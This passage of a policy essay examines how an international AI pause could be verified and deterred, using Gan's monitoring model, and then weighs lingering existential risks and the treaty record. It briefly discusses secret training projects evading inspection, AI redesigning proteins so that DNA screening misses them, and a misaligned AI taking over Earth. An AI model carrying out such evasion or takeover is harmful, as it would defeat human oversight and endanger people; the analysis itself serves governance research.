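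Scher's proposals use this weakness. Inspectors would check the code of every large training run in a monitored data centre for new methods that the agreement prohibited. Secret research would then be of little use in the largest data centres, even if nobody had found the researchers. Automated tools could do most of the review and report only suspected violations, so that inspectors would not need to read a company's secrets. But inspectors would have to be sure that the owner had submitted all the code and that nobody could trick the tools.

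Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work, which governments could use immediately, to be the most useful for detecting secret projects. America's financial regulator pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families. Inspectors could also work permanently inside AI companies, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

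These methods rely on the small number of people who can advance the leading models. Most of them would probably stop if the research became a crime. Scher guesses that total research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

AI could undermine this advantage by doing the research itself. If AI replaced most of the hundreds of experts a project would otherwise need, very few people might be left who could inform on it. Such a project would need only compute, which is why Scher considers unknown data centres the hardest problem. But if inspectors knew where the AI systems were running, they could monitor them much more closely than human researchers, without raising the same legal and moral objections.

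The Plan A team hopes that lie detectors and AI auditors that protect confidential information will eventually help to expose hidden projects. But research has not shown that polygraphs, the existing lie detectors, are reliable for screening staff. Scher warns that governments could use surveillance of researchers for political repression or to suppress legitimate work. This danger is small with whistleblower protections but considerable with software that monitors everything a researcher does.

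### When inspections threaten security

A country may refuse to admit inspectors even if the inspections would be reliable. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness that assures others of a country's compliance can also threaten its security (summarised by the economist Gan in *Agreements Have a Clock*, 2026).

Suppose China would sign an AI agreement only if its inspectors could enter American military data centres. The visits might show that the United States was complying, but they might also reveal its war plans and the best places to attack. If China needed more access than the United States could safely allow, there would be no agreement, even if both governments wanted mutual restraint and would have kept their promises.

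The problem is worse for AI than for nuclear weapons in one respect, because a useful training method may be short enough for an inspector to remember and copy. A government might therefore suspect that its rival wanted inspections mainly to catch up.

Equipment that reveals only whether someone has broken a rule would help protect secrets of this kind, but it can't conceal a data centre's location or size, which would be useful information in a war. Harack thinks early research on verification could make later agreements easier by reducing both the costs and the security concerns, but expects severe political difficulties in regulating AI inside weapons and other mobile devices. Governments may be least willing to open their most sensitive military systems to inspection, and those may be the systems their rivals most want to inspect.

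### How much monitoring would deter a breakout

Inspectors don't have to catch every cheat to make cheating unattractive. Gan's model calculates how much monitoring would be enough and whether governments would pay for it. In the model, two countries, a leader and a follower, have agreed to pause the development of more capable AI while they continue safety research. Either could secretly break out of the pause by resuming development. If the other discovers the breakout in time, it can restart its own programme, and the two then race.

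Gan gives each government the same values as the ambitious government in the earlier example, with survival worth 1 and control of the future worth 4. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither side advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. After subtracting 0.8 for the cost of development or 0.2 for the cost of waiting, the payoffs are:

| Outcome for a government | Calculation | Payoff |
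|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival does not respond in time | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, but monitoring can change that. Let *m* be the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect a secret programme, and *w* the response window in months. The chance that a breakout escapes detection throughout the window is e^(−*mw*). A government that cheats gets 3.2 if it escapes and 1.0 if its rival catches it, so it has no reason to cheat when:

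3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5

This requires e^(−*mw*) to be no more than about 0.68, or *mw* to be at least 0.383. Inspectors therefore need only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time. With a window of 12 months, *m* has to be about 0.032, so inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme. The threat is credible because a government that finds one gets 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by waiting.

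Monitoring also has to be cheap enough that both countries still gain from the agreement. In the example, monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*, and mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more to each than a race, so *m* can't exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Together, the two limits mean the agreement can work only if the window is at least 0.383/(1.5/27), or about 6.9 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

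### Why the response window shrinks

The follower in Gan's example is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. At first it makes 81 per cent of its progress by learning from the leader's work. As it gets closer, it has less left to learn from the leader, so it has to rely more on its own slower research.

During the pause, the gap between the two countries' AI stays the same, but compute doubles every six months. A follower that breaks out after a year therefore starts with the same AI as before and four times as much compute. Gan assumes that four times the compute doubles the speed of research. The follower's catch-up time, which sets the leader's deadline for responding, falls steadily:

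| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Average time to a finding that would deter it, in months | Payoff from the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by the end of the second year both governments would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Cooperation stops being possible at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. Other assumptions move this date considerably:

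| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart development | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research and lets inspectors check it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It cannot start |

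This version of the model stops applying at month 31.8 because a breakout started after that could not succeed before the planned 36-month pause ends. This does not mean that cooperation fails then. Matching safety research helps by making the pause safer, which gives both governments more to lose by cheating.

The last row of the table is a problem for Plan A, which is meant to let other developers catch up. A follower that was six months behind but had the leader's compute would need only 4.4 months to draw level, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement between such rivals could start if monitoring cost half as much. For two countries that were already equal, the result depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead were 12 months of progress, cooperation could last until month 12.4, but if it were six months, cooperation could not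 begin. Plan A proposes a pause of about five years. It seems to recognise that the agreement is fragile, since Friedman reports that it gives a roughly 48 per cent chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

However, Plan A's controls on new chips would slow the fall in catch-up time in Gan's model. That time falls because a secret programme can use more compute each month. If every new chip went to an audited data centre, a hidden programme would have only the chips it already had, and catching up would take as long in the third year as in the first. A government could still divert its declared data centres, but inspectors would have the best chance of noticing that.

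### How far to trust the model

The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose as illustrations. No evidence shows how much any government values survival or control, and the cost of monitoring is also an assumption. The model shows how these quantities affect an agreement, but it cannot predict that a real agreement would last 18.9 months.

It also defines success in a way that may not satisfy people who fear extinction. At the lowest level of monitoring that deters a rational government, a breakout that happened anyway would still have a 68 per cent chance of succeeding. Reducing that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would require an *m* of about 0.19. Monitoring would then cost each country 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it. Both governments would accept that standard only if monitoring became over 70 per cent cheaper.

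A follower that overtakes the leader may still lose. In Gan's example, a follower that broke out on the first day would pass the paused leader, but the leader would restart at month 36 and still be the first to surpass human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. The breakout would succeed only if the follower could exploit its temporary lead, perhaps with a military attack. If only finishing first mattered, Gan's deadline would be too strict.

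The results also depend on the assumed risks. Gan tested the higher risks in the scenario the model is based on, where a race at the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. The leader would then prefer to keep waiting even after it caught the follower cheating, so its threat to restart would not deter the follower. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes credible at month 6.1. Cooperation can hold only from then until month 10.4. A very dangerous race gives governments more reason to agree, but it can also make the usual response to cheating too dangerous to carry out.

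Finally, a pause may not prevent a catastrophe after it ends. If the first country to finish can stop the other's AI from causing a disaster, a 24-month pause that both sides keep leaves a 7 per cent risk, compared with 80 per cent for an immediate race. If the second country continues and can still cause a disaster, the risk is 79 per cent with the pause and 99 per cent with the race. Most of the pause's benefit therefore depends on the first country's ability to prevent such a disaster, or on safety research in the second. In Gan's model, the follower learns about safety at only half the leader's full-speed rate, which is another reason to include safety research in the agreement.

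### Why biological work is harder to monitor

Biology has no equivalent of the few factories that make advanced chips. Universities, hospitals and vaccine companies all use equipment that could also help someone make a weapon. The team that assembled horsepox spent about US$100,000, while *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the hardware for a leading AI supercomputer costs billions. Inspectors looking for a dangerous biological project would therefore have to consider very many ordinary laboratories.

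Counting materials is also much less useful for microbes than for chips. Inspectors can compare the number of chips a factory sold with the number they find, but microbes multiply, so a laboratory with a small sample today may have a large quantity next week. Companies that make DNA to order offer a partial checkpoint, as chip factories do, because they can check customers' orders for dangerous sequences, but this helps only if nearly all of them do it.

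Even an inspector in the right laboratory may not be able to tell what the work is for. Scientists sometimes study dangerous pathogens to develop vaccines, and their purpose may be clear only from their plans. Inspectors of AI research face a similar difficulty when the same experiment could make a model safer or more capable. Interviews, records and whistleblowers are therefore important in both fields.

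Chemical weapons inspections are the nearest model for biological ones, since many factories handle chemicals with both peaceful and military uses. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff and examine records. Members can also demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member's territory, and that member has no right to refuse, but nobody has yet used this power. Similar rules for biology would raise the problem Coe and Vaynman describe at far more sites, because inspections would expose companies' valuable strains and methods, and might show a rival which diseases a country could not treat.

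Gan's response to cheating does not work well for biology either. A country that catches its rival training a forbidden AI can restart its own programme and try to keep its lead, but making a second pathogen would not protect anyone from the first. The threat of a race would also do little to deter a small group that wanted to cause a catastrophe. The first clear sign of such a group may be an outbreak, and the response window is then the time before the disease spreads widely. Better disease monitoring, air filters and stocks of masks can lengthen that window even if no one finds the laboratory in advance.

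AI may come to resemble biology as training requires fewer chips. Suppose a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today and the requirement keeps falling by two-thirds each year, as it has in the past. It would need about 1,200 chips after four years and 15 after eight. An agreement that restricted research might slow this trend, but if the trend continued, inspectors would eventually be looking for a room with a few ordinary-looking machines.

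## Whether the danger remains once AI is under control

An agreement that kept AI under control would still leave nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens in the world. Toby Ord's estimates put the existential risk from causes other than AI at about 7 per cent over the coming century. If the risk stayed the same each century, humanity would have about a 48 per cent chance of avoiding existential catastrophe for ten centuries. States may therefore have to keep coordinating for a very long time, unless something makes the risk fall and stay low.

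Ord calls this goal existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". *What is existential security* reprints passages from his book *The Precipice* in which he compares existential risk to a budget. Humanity can take only a limited amount of risk over its whole future, and each generation uses some of it. The table shows the chance of avoiding catastrophe on four possible paths.

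| Yearly risk | For 100 years | For 1,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 37% | Almost none | None |
| Stays at 0.1% | 90% | 37% | None |
| Starts at 1% and halves every ten years | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Starts at 1% and halves every fifty years | 47% | 37% | 37% |

If the yearly risk is constant, it eventually adds up to more than any fixed budget, but if it falls, it may not. On the third path, the risk halves every decade, so the yearly risks add up to 10 percentage points in the first decade, 5 in the second and 2.5 in the third, and the total never exceeds 20 points. If the risk instead takes fifty years to halve, the total approaches 100 points and the chance of lasting survival is less than half as high.

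Ord thinks a steady fall in existential risk may be easier to achieve than it sounds, because an institution that one generation builds can protect later ones too. There may also be a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover. A constant risk would be acceptable only if it were extremely small. The commentary on his book gives the example of 1 in 100 trillion a year, which adds up to about 1 per cent over a trillion years.

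The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that many civilisations pass through a "time of perils", in which they invent the means to destroy themselves and the survivors learn to place limits on what they do. If humanity is in such a period, the need for coordination may be urgent but temporary.

### Why a lasting fall in risk needs an explanation

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues that people who think existential risk is high have given little reason to expect it to fall. They blame the present danger on powerful new technology, but future technology will be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Nielsen (2024) likewise describes a recurring problem in which deeper scientific understanding increases people's power both to improve the world and to damage it.

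Thorstad uses a simple model to show how much the value of the future depends on whether the danger remains. If every century has the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of extinction, the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. The future is then worth four centuries of human life at a risk of 20 per cent a century, and nearly a thousand at 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that a treaty cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and has no effect on later centuries. If the risk returns to 20 per cent and stays there, a treaty that cuts it by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century. If the perils last *N* centuries and the risk then falls for good, the treaty is worth:

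*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹*S*

Here *S* is the value of a future that begins in safety. The first term counts the benefit during the dangerous period, and the second counts the better chance of getting through it. With *r* at 20 per cent and *f* at a tenth, the treaty is worth this many centuries:

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
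|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

An agreement that gets the world safely past superintelligence is therefore worth up to 100 times as much if later generations keep the remaining risk very low. This difference matters most to people who value the distant future, while for everyone else, protecting people alive today may be reason enough to want such an agreement.

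Thorstad considers several reasons why the risk might fall, including that humanity could become wiser, for example by becoming more united. He replies that several countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's people, so uniting the world would multiply the number of people such a country cares about by at most twenty. This is far too little to explain the fall in risk that optimists need.

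This reply is based only on how much a government would care about safety, so it underestimates the benefit of unity, which could also remove the reason for a dangerous race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, two bitter rivals that did not know how strong they were took a 25 per cent risk of disaster, while a single team would have had no reason to take any risk. But unity would not stop a lone attacker or an accident.

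Economic growth is another possible reason, and Thorstad considers it one of the best. In a 2020 paper, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that as people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his model, risk is proportional to *C*^ε/*H*^β, where *C* is consumption and *H* is the output of the safety industry. If both exponents are 1, doubling consumption while quadrupling safety output halves the risk.

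Thorstad objects that the risks from AI and bioterrorism come from new technology, not consumption. A newer version of the model partly answers this objection. Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture reports that Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) let technology raise the risk directly, and find that faster growth can make the world safer or more dangerous depending on how it affects protection. A participant in the online discussion *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* thought the original result depended mainly on the assumption that safety research cuts risk exponentially and fast, though he had not checked this.

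The original model also assumes that society spends the best possible amount on safety. Thorstad points out that free riding is likely to leave countries spending too little. The growth argument can't show that coordination is unnecessary, because it assumes that people have already solved the free-rider problem.

### Whether aligned AI would end the perils

Thorstad deliberately left out the argument that AI itself could end the dangerous period, though many people who worry about existential risk rely on it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) mentions that safe AI could automate many ways of preventing other catastrophes. Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, quotes a supporter who expects the yearly risk to approach zero within a few centuries, partly because aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI "and many other things".

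Bernard, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, lists what would have to be true for this to work:

- Aligned AI is capable enough to deal with the other existential risks.
- It prevents anyone from successfully using a misaligned AI.
- It stays aligned indefinitely.
- Nobody who would misuse it ever controls it.
- People or their AI systems notice every new danger in time.

If the five conditions were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, there would be a 33 per cent chance that all of them held. At 95 per cent each, the chance would be 77 per cent. Bernard notes that several are probably correlated, which would improve the odds. For example, an AI that could prevent pandemics would probably also be good at stopping a rival AI. But developers might have to make an AI less capable to keep it aligned, and it might then be too weak to solve the other problems.

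Some of those problems are political. A superintelligence might know how to prevent a war between great powers, but their governments would still have to take its advice or give it the power to overrule them.

AI could also make the world more dangerous before making it safer. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think AI is more likely than not to compress a century of technological progress into a decade if companies keep scaling it up. They expect this to raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe significantly for many years, because people would have little time to adapt to each new weapon.

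MacAskill and Moorhouse also reject the argument that all work on these dangers can wait because nothing else will matter if alignment fails, and superintelligence can solve the rest if it succeeds. They agree that some work can wait, but a small group could use weaker AI to seize power before superintelligence was available to help anyone else. Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's resources to a 20 per cent chance of getting everything. Once one of them had won, it would have no reason to share, so they would have to make the deal early and in a form that the winner could not break.

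### Whether attack outpaces defence

How much danger remains depends partly on the weapons that AI helps people invent. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of drones the size of a large beetle, each carrying explosives or poison. Ten billion of them, more than one for every person alive, would take up about 160,000 cubic metres and fit inside one large aircraft hangar, so somebody could build them in secret. A swarm of drones is also currently much cheaper to build than to defend against.

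Older weapons could become more dangerous if governments built many more of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that today's nuclear arsenals could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, but they think one would be much more likely if robots expanded the world's industry a thousandfold and governments expanded their arsenals to match.

In biology, AI is already helping both attack and defence. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) describes research from late 2025 in which AI tools redesigned dangerous proteins. The new versions kept their function, but most commercial programs for screening DNA orders failed to recognise them. This weakens one of the few checkpoints in biology. The commission also expects AI to help doctors spot unusual patterns of disease and develop treatments faster. It says no federal framework yet requires American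 developers to test their models for biological risks before releasing them.

Experts disagree about why biological attacks have killed so few people. Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture cites a count of 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people in total. He concludes that the attackers lacked the ability to do more. But a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says in its summary of a 2026 biosecurity workshop that the technical barriers seem low and that the near absence of attacks has no good explanation (CGSR 2026). The taboo against such weapons may be stronger than people assume.

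If Leigh is right, AI that teaches amateurs to make pathogens would remove the main protection. If the taboo matters more, the spread of knowledge is less dangerous, though a single person who ignored the taboo could still do enormous harm. At least one case supports Leigh's explanation. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo repeatedly tried to use biological agents but had no large-scale success.

Nuclear stability depends on a different balance. A government is unlikely to attack a rival that can retaliate, so AI would increase the danger of war if it made retaliation easier to prevent. A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows how quickly this could change. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the rival's arsenal, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the cost of attacking. A government gains from striking only if it values victory at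 more than:

[*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/π

Suppose *I* is 1 and *D* is 100. If a strike has a 1 per cent chance of success, victory would have to be worth 10,000 to justify it. The threshold falls to 102 at 50 per cent, about 12 at 90 per cent and about 2 at 99 per cent. AI that could track missile submarines might therefore make an attack attractive to a government that had never considered one. A good missile shield would have a similar effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a country might strike early if it expected its rival to complete a shield first.

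Military AI could also make a crisis harder to control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that governments are adopting it quickly without recognising how it might affect deterrence. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites an earlier argument that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signals that nuclear powers send one another. Experiments have found that people may take a nuclear threat more seriously when an automated system backs it, because leaders have less control over whether to carry it out. Automation may therefore help deter a deliberate attack, but it makes a mistaken one harder to stop.

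Alignment would not remove these dangers, because an aligned AI might design the weapon or find the submarines on its owner's orders.

### Whether distance in space protects

In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) doubts that dealing with existential risks one by one will be enough for humanity to survive in the long run. He suspects that survival requires "a real game-changer". Settling other planets might be one, since a disaster on Earth would no longer kill everyone.

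Thorstad replies that space settlement mainly protects against natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are a small part of the total risk. Ord puts the natural existential risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risks. A few colonists on Mars would probably not stop an AI that had taken over the Earth, and attackers who could infect the whole Earth might also be able to send the disease to other planets.

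The benefit depends on how independent the settlements' risks are. Suppose humanity has ten settlements, each with a 1 per cent yearly risk of destruction. If the risks are independent and nobody rebuilds a settlement, the chance of losing all ten within a century is about 1 per cent. If a tenth of each settlement's risk comes from disasters that would destroy them all, such as a hostile AI, the chance of losing all ten rises to about 10 per cent.

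Settling other star systems would offer more protection, because an attack would take years to arrive. Thorstad expects such settlement to be many millennia away, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could happen much sooner after an intelligence explosion. Small probes travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light could reach the nearest ten star systems in around a decade, carrying the information and machinery to start a new civilisation. Defenders might also have the advantage, since a cloud of dust around a star would almost certainly destroy a ship arriving at that speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they know of no standard study of this question, so their conclusion is tentative.

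The same advantage could make the first division of space permanent, because a country that reached a star system first could keep it. Even before countries reach other stars, the Solar System might become a new source of conflict. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so a country that built most of its industry in space could dominate all the others without fighting.

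Space technology can be directly dangerous too. Asteroid defence needs little diplomacy when one country can build it for everyone, but Thorstad notes that technology able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Ord therefore thinks research on deflection would be a bad idea. States would need to control such technology jointly, or at least monitor each other's use of it.

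MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement banning settlement probes from leaving the Solar System, either for now or without wide approval. Governments would have to agree before the first launch, because nobody could catch a probe moving at almost the speed of light. Existing rules may also last a long time. The last significant space agreement has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and they expect major new ones by around 2027.

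### One authority, a few or many

The remaining risks depend on who controls aligned AI.

| Who controls aligned AI | Main dangers that remain | Coordination needed |
|---|---|---|
| One authority | Permanent misrule, or a mistake nobody can correct | Agreement on its powers before it forms, and a way to change them later |
| A few governments | A first strike, an arms race, or one of them overtaking the rest | Arms control, shared rules for space, and limits on the spread of AI and dangerous biology |
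| Many owners | Terrorism, blackmail, and damage that adds up | Rules that almost everyone obeys, or defences that work when some people do not |

A single authority could prevent war and stop dangerous research, so it comes closest to ending the need for coordination between states. But its mistakes could last. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a regime could keep a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and use it to replace officials indefinitely, so their loyalty would never fade. Coordination would be hardest at the beginning, when states had to agree on how to choose the authority's leaders and when to review its powers. Afterwards, people would still need to coordinate within the new order to hold the authority accountable.

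With a few governments in control, war is probably the main danger. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* concluded that such a world might survive for a while but not indefinitely, unless the AI systems found a better way to coordinate. The balance of power might not last either. If growth keeps accelerating, a government with a fixed head start gets further and further ahead. In a toy example by MacAskill and Moorhouse, one economy is always one period ahead of another on the same path. The leading economy is about 20 times as large as the other after one period and 150 times as large after two. Governments that wanted to preserve the balance would have to share technology or resources while they were still roughly equal.

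A small number of governments can at least negotiate directly. Five have ten relationships to manage, while a thousand independent owners have almost 500,000. Each owner in the larger group also has to be far more reliable. If any attack would be fatal, keeping the total risk below 10 per cent for a century would mean that each of five owners could have a yearly chance of attacking of no more than about 1 in 4,700. With a thousand owners, the limit is about 1 in 950,000. Defences that stopped 99 attacks out of 100 would relax that limit to about 1 in 9,500, so good defences could let a world with many owners tolerate nearly as much risk from each as a world with a few.

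Blackmail would remain a problem even with AI under control. A government that cares about millions of people cannot credibly threaten to release a plague that would kill them, but a reckless group can. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore fear that weapons suited to blackmail would give power to the people least fit to have it. If potential targets agreed never to give in, blackmailers would have much less reason to make threats, though each target would be tempted to break the agreement when threatened.

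Even if nobody misused AI, peaceful owners could together cause a catastrophe. If fusion power stations produced half as much energy as the sunlight falling on the Earth, their heat would eventually warm it by tens of degrees. People now use energy equal to about 0.01 per cent of that sunlight. If energy use doubled every year, as the economy does in Plan A, it would reach 50 per cent in a little over twelve years. Each owner would gain from building another power station and bear only a small part of the damage. The owners could prevent this only by agreeing on a limit or moving their industry into space.

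### What would show that coordination is no longer needed

A long period without disaster would be weak evidence of safety. If the yearly risk were 1 per cent, humanity would have about a 61 per cent chance of getting through fifty years. Ruling out a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence would take almost 3,000 years without disaster. Also, only survivors could examine the record, so it would show no extinction however high the risk had been.

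Governments would learn more from evidence about the causes of catastrophe. They could have teams use the best available AI to attack their defences in simulations, and see whether the teams kept failing as AI improved. They could count near misses, such as false nuclear alarms and laboratory leaks, which are much more common than catastrophes. Independent researchers could check whether each new generation of AI was still aligned. AI systems could also search for new ways to cause mass destruction, though this would require very tight security. If they found none over many years, that would support Ord's suggestion that the stock of dangerous technologies is limited.

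Low risk in a world with working agreements would not show that the danger had gone, because inspections and limits might be what kept the risk low. Governments would need to know whether it would stay low if a major power withdrew or an important treaty collapsed. For a pandemic, that might mean showing that each country's own air filters, masks and vaccines could stop an outbreak that began in a country with no controls. For nuclear war, it might mean showing that no country could gain from a first strike even if all inspections ended.

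Smallpox is a warning that a danger can return after it has been brought under control. Once the disease was eradicated, most countries could safely ignore it, until scientists assembled horsepox, a related virus, and showed that somebody might be able to recreate smallpox.

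## What the record of international agreements shows

Governments have tried to control dangerous technology by treaty since at least 1899, when several agreed not to use shells that spread poison gas. Their clearest success has been in controlling chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Agreements on nuclear weapons have achieved some of their aims. The ban on biological weapons did not stop the Soviet Union from running the largest biological weapons programme in history.

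### Whether treaties achieve their aims

Hoffman and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, looked for every study that had measured what a treaty achieved. The legal scholar Steven Hoffman, who led the work, described for Democracy Without Borders how his team searched 11 databases over ten years, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies. The team then statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones.

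Most treaties have failed to produce their intended effects. Only those on trade and finance have consistently succeeded, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security have not. Some may have done harm. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child probably led to more child labour.

Treaties that worked seemed to do so by changing what governments considered normal, not through slower legal processes. Enforcement was the only feature drafters controlled that seemed able to improve treaties outside trade and finance. Poirier and Hoffman make this one of their main points for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Under the research plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, enforcement included "naming and shaming" as well as fines and legal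 penalties.

These findings are discouraging for anyone who wants a treaty on AI or pandemics, but they rest on a small sample. The world has over 250,000 treaties, so even if each of the 224 studies had covered a different one, together they would have covered fewer than one in a thousand. *Lessons for COP30 3 reasons why environmental treaties consistently fail* wrongly describes the review as an analysis of all 250,000. Results also depend on what researchers measure. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a separate study of child deaths and vaccination, mentions earlier work that found a weak benefit for measles vaccination and none for another routine vaccine.

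Treaties against rare catastrophes are especially hard to evaluate in this way. If a treaty halved the yearly risk of nuclear war from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, fifty years of peace would be only about 1.3 times as likely with the treaty as without it, so those years would be weak evidence that the treaty worked, even though halving the risk would be an enormous benefit. Trade is much easier to study because it changes every year in every country.

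### Treaties that states never signed

States also choose which treaties to join. Suppose 20 states do not want to build a certain weapon and five do. If the 20 sign a ban and the five stay out, every member will comply but the treaty will have prevented nothing. Other governments sign without intending to comply. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* suggests that they may sign to get into an international organisation or escape criticism.

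Selection can also make treaties look worse. Countries with a severe problem may be the most eager to sign, and a researcher who compares them with countries that never had the problem will underestimate the treaty's effect. Selection may also explain the finding about enforcement. Governments accept penalties most readily for rules they want to follow anyway, so the treaties with penalties might have done well without them.

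A list of treaties in force makes states look better at cooperating than they are, because it omits failed negotiations. It leaves out the inspection system for the ban on biological weapons, which governments gave up on in 2001, and the United States' plan for nuclear weapons, which was proposed 22 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty and was far stricter. Because the strictest proposals were never adopted, nobody knows how well they would have worked.

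The table therefore includes that failed plan alongside five agreements that states did adopt.

| Agreement | Who stood to gain | What others could check | What happened to violators | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, for international control of atomic energy | Everyone in principle, but the Soviet Union expected to stay behind | All dangerous nuclear work, from the mines onwards | Punishment that no country could veto | Never took effect |
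| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nuclear powers kept their weapons, and others got civilian technology and safer neighbours | Nuclear material, at first mainly at declared sites | Sanctions for some, bombing for others | Since 1970 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | States that saw little use for the weapons | Almost nothing | No penalty for the Soviet Union | Since 1975 |
| Montreal Protocol, on the ozone layer | Nearly everyone | Trade, production reports and the air itself | Loss of trade, or pressure to comply | Since 1989 |
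| START treaties, on long-range nuclear weapons | Both nuclear superpowers | Missiles, bombers and deployed warheads | The other side stopped cooperating too | 1994–2009 and 2011–2026 |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Poor countries would get vaccines, and everyone earlier warning | Mostly members' own reports | No penalties | Not yet in force |

### Who gives up the bomb first

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear work and inspect the harmless uses. Anyone who broke the rules would face swift punishment, which the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto. The United States then had about nine atomic bombs and was the only country able to make more. Under the plan, it would stop making them and dispose of its stock once the controls were working.

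The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and then work out the controls. Under the American order, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and abandon its secret bomb project while the United States still had a monopoly. The Soviet order would have required the United States to disarm before it could check anything in a closed country. Soviet leaders also expected Western governments to outvote them in the new authority.

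The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Historians disagree about whether either government really wanted a deal. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build the bomb, and Baruch knew that the Soviet Union would find his demand about the veto hard to accept.

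Plan A avoids the problem of who goes first by having both countries stop training at the same time. Aschenbrenner's proposal is closer to Baruch's, because the United States would keep its lead and ask other countries to trust its promises. The Soviet Union needed only a few years of secret work to escape that position, and China might try to do the same.

### What non-proliferation achieved

The Non-Proliferation Treaty required much less. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and barred the other members from having any. In return, those members could get help with civilian nuclear power, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that members without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Members made the treaty permanent in 1995.

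In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since most of its roughly 190 members never had a serious weapons programme. American protection gave West Germany and Japan less reason to want a bomb, and American pressure helped to stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. The treaty still gave hesitant governments some assurance that their neighbours were not building a bomb. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991.

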